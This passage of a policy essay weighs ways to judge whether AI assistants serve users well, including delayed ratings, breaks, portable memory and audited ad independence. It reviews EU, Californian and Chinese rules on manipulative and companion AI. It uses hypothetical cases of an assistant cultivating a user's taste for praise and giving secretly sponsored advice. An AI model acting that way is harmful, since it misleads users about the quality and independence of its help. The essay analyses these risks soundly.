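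A company could wait some weeks before asking users to rate an answer. By then the novelist may have heard from publishers, and a man who let his assistant write to his girlfriend may know how she reacted. But waiting would not help with Alice, whose assistant left her content with eating fast food. The company would also need to record what she wanted at the start and survey users who had left.

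Users could reasonably object to paternalism if the company trains its assistant to satisfy their later judgement at the expense of their present request, but not if it only offers an optional survey. A grieving man who asks for comfort tonight may think next month that he should have had advice, but it's not obvious that his later opinion should count for more.

A period without the assistant, say two weeks before each annual renewal, would show the user whether she missed it and what she could still do alone. It might have to be longer, because the first days may mostly show the temporary effects of stopping, like the headaches people get when they give up coffee. The withdrawal of GPT-4o was an accidental trial of this kind, but a poor one. In August OpenAI restored the model within days. After February, the number of posts gradually fell, but campaigners who stopped posting may have been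 content, resigned or tired.

A compulsory break is openly paternalistic. It would take away something an adult had paid for and could deprive a lonely user of their only company. A voluntary break avoids this objection, but the people who depend on the assistant most would probably be the least willing to take one. A milder rule would end automatic renewal, so that a subscription lapsed unless the user decided to continue, and the user would lose only the convenience of not having to decide.

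Portable memory would let users take an assistant's record of them to a rival. If this cut the novelist's cost of switching from £60 to £5, the better assistant would make up that cost in a month, and her decision to stay would be stronger evidence that she was well served. Portable memory is the least paternalistic of the four measures for users, because it adds an option and removes none. The company could complain that it had to help its competitors. The novelist's privacy would also be at risk, since a second company would hold her intimate history and could use it to influence her. Portable memory would not have helped Rui, because a user can move notes about a companion to another model, but not the original model's manner, unless the company releases the model itself.

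OpenAI says it already keeps ChatGPT's ordinary answers independent of advertising. If the law required this and outsiders audited it, users wouldn't have to take the company's word for it. Their satisfaction would then be better evidence about the advice, because no sponsor could have influenced it in ways they couldn't detect. The paternalism objection is that some people would happily accept sponsored advice for a lower price. A regulator could meet this objection by requiring a label instead of banning the practice. But users learn little from a label if the sponsor's influence is in what the answer leaves out.

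### The law in Europe, California and China

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It might well cover secretly sponsored advice about a dangerous medicine. It almost certainly would not cover the novelist's growing taste for praise, because nobody deceived her and the harm is small. Alice's health may suffer seriously, but her assistant's developers never set out to manipulate her, so it is doubtful whether the ban covers her case.

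The European ban is hard to criticize as paternalistic because it protects a person's own decision from interference. But officials still have to judge what counts as significant harm, and a user may disagree with them.

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person could think it was human, and they must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours during long conversations. The law takes almost nothing away from adults, and most people accept some paternalism towards children. But an adult's choice to use a companion reveals little more under the law than it did before, because nearly everyone who uses one already knows it is a program. Some users come to believe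 that the program is conscious, and a notice that it is an AI does not address that belief.

China's rules, which came into force on 15 July 2026, are more demanding. Their aims include national security and the public interest as well as the protection of individuals (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). They cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exempt customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research (Xinhua, 2026). Providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis, limit excessive use and give users full control over their personal data. Article 19 also requires a convenient way to leave the service (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*).

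Like portable memory, the Chinese provisions on data and leaving make it easier to leave, so a user's decision to stay is more informative. The limit on excessive use is much more open to the charge of paternalism, because someone other than the user has to decide how much is too much. It may restrict a widower with nobody else to talk to as well as a man who is neglecting his friends. Sugden's exception would support such limits only if users ask for them. The duty to detect distress is also a concern because it requires providers to monitor conversations closely, and a less scrupulous provider could use what it learns to sell to someone who is desperate.

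The exemption for work and education would also be hard to apply to a general assistant. About 13% of the posts in Lai's sample described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, about 27% expressed attachment to it, and 6% did both. A regulator trying to limit companionship without limiting work would have to separate two uses of the same model, sometimes by the same person in the same conversation.

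Europe's general data-protection law already gives some support to portable memory, because it lets people who have provided personal data to one company move it to another. That right probably doesn't cover what a company has inferred about them. The novelist could take her chapters to a rival company, but perhaps not her assistant's observation that she overuses adverbs.
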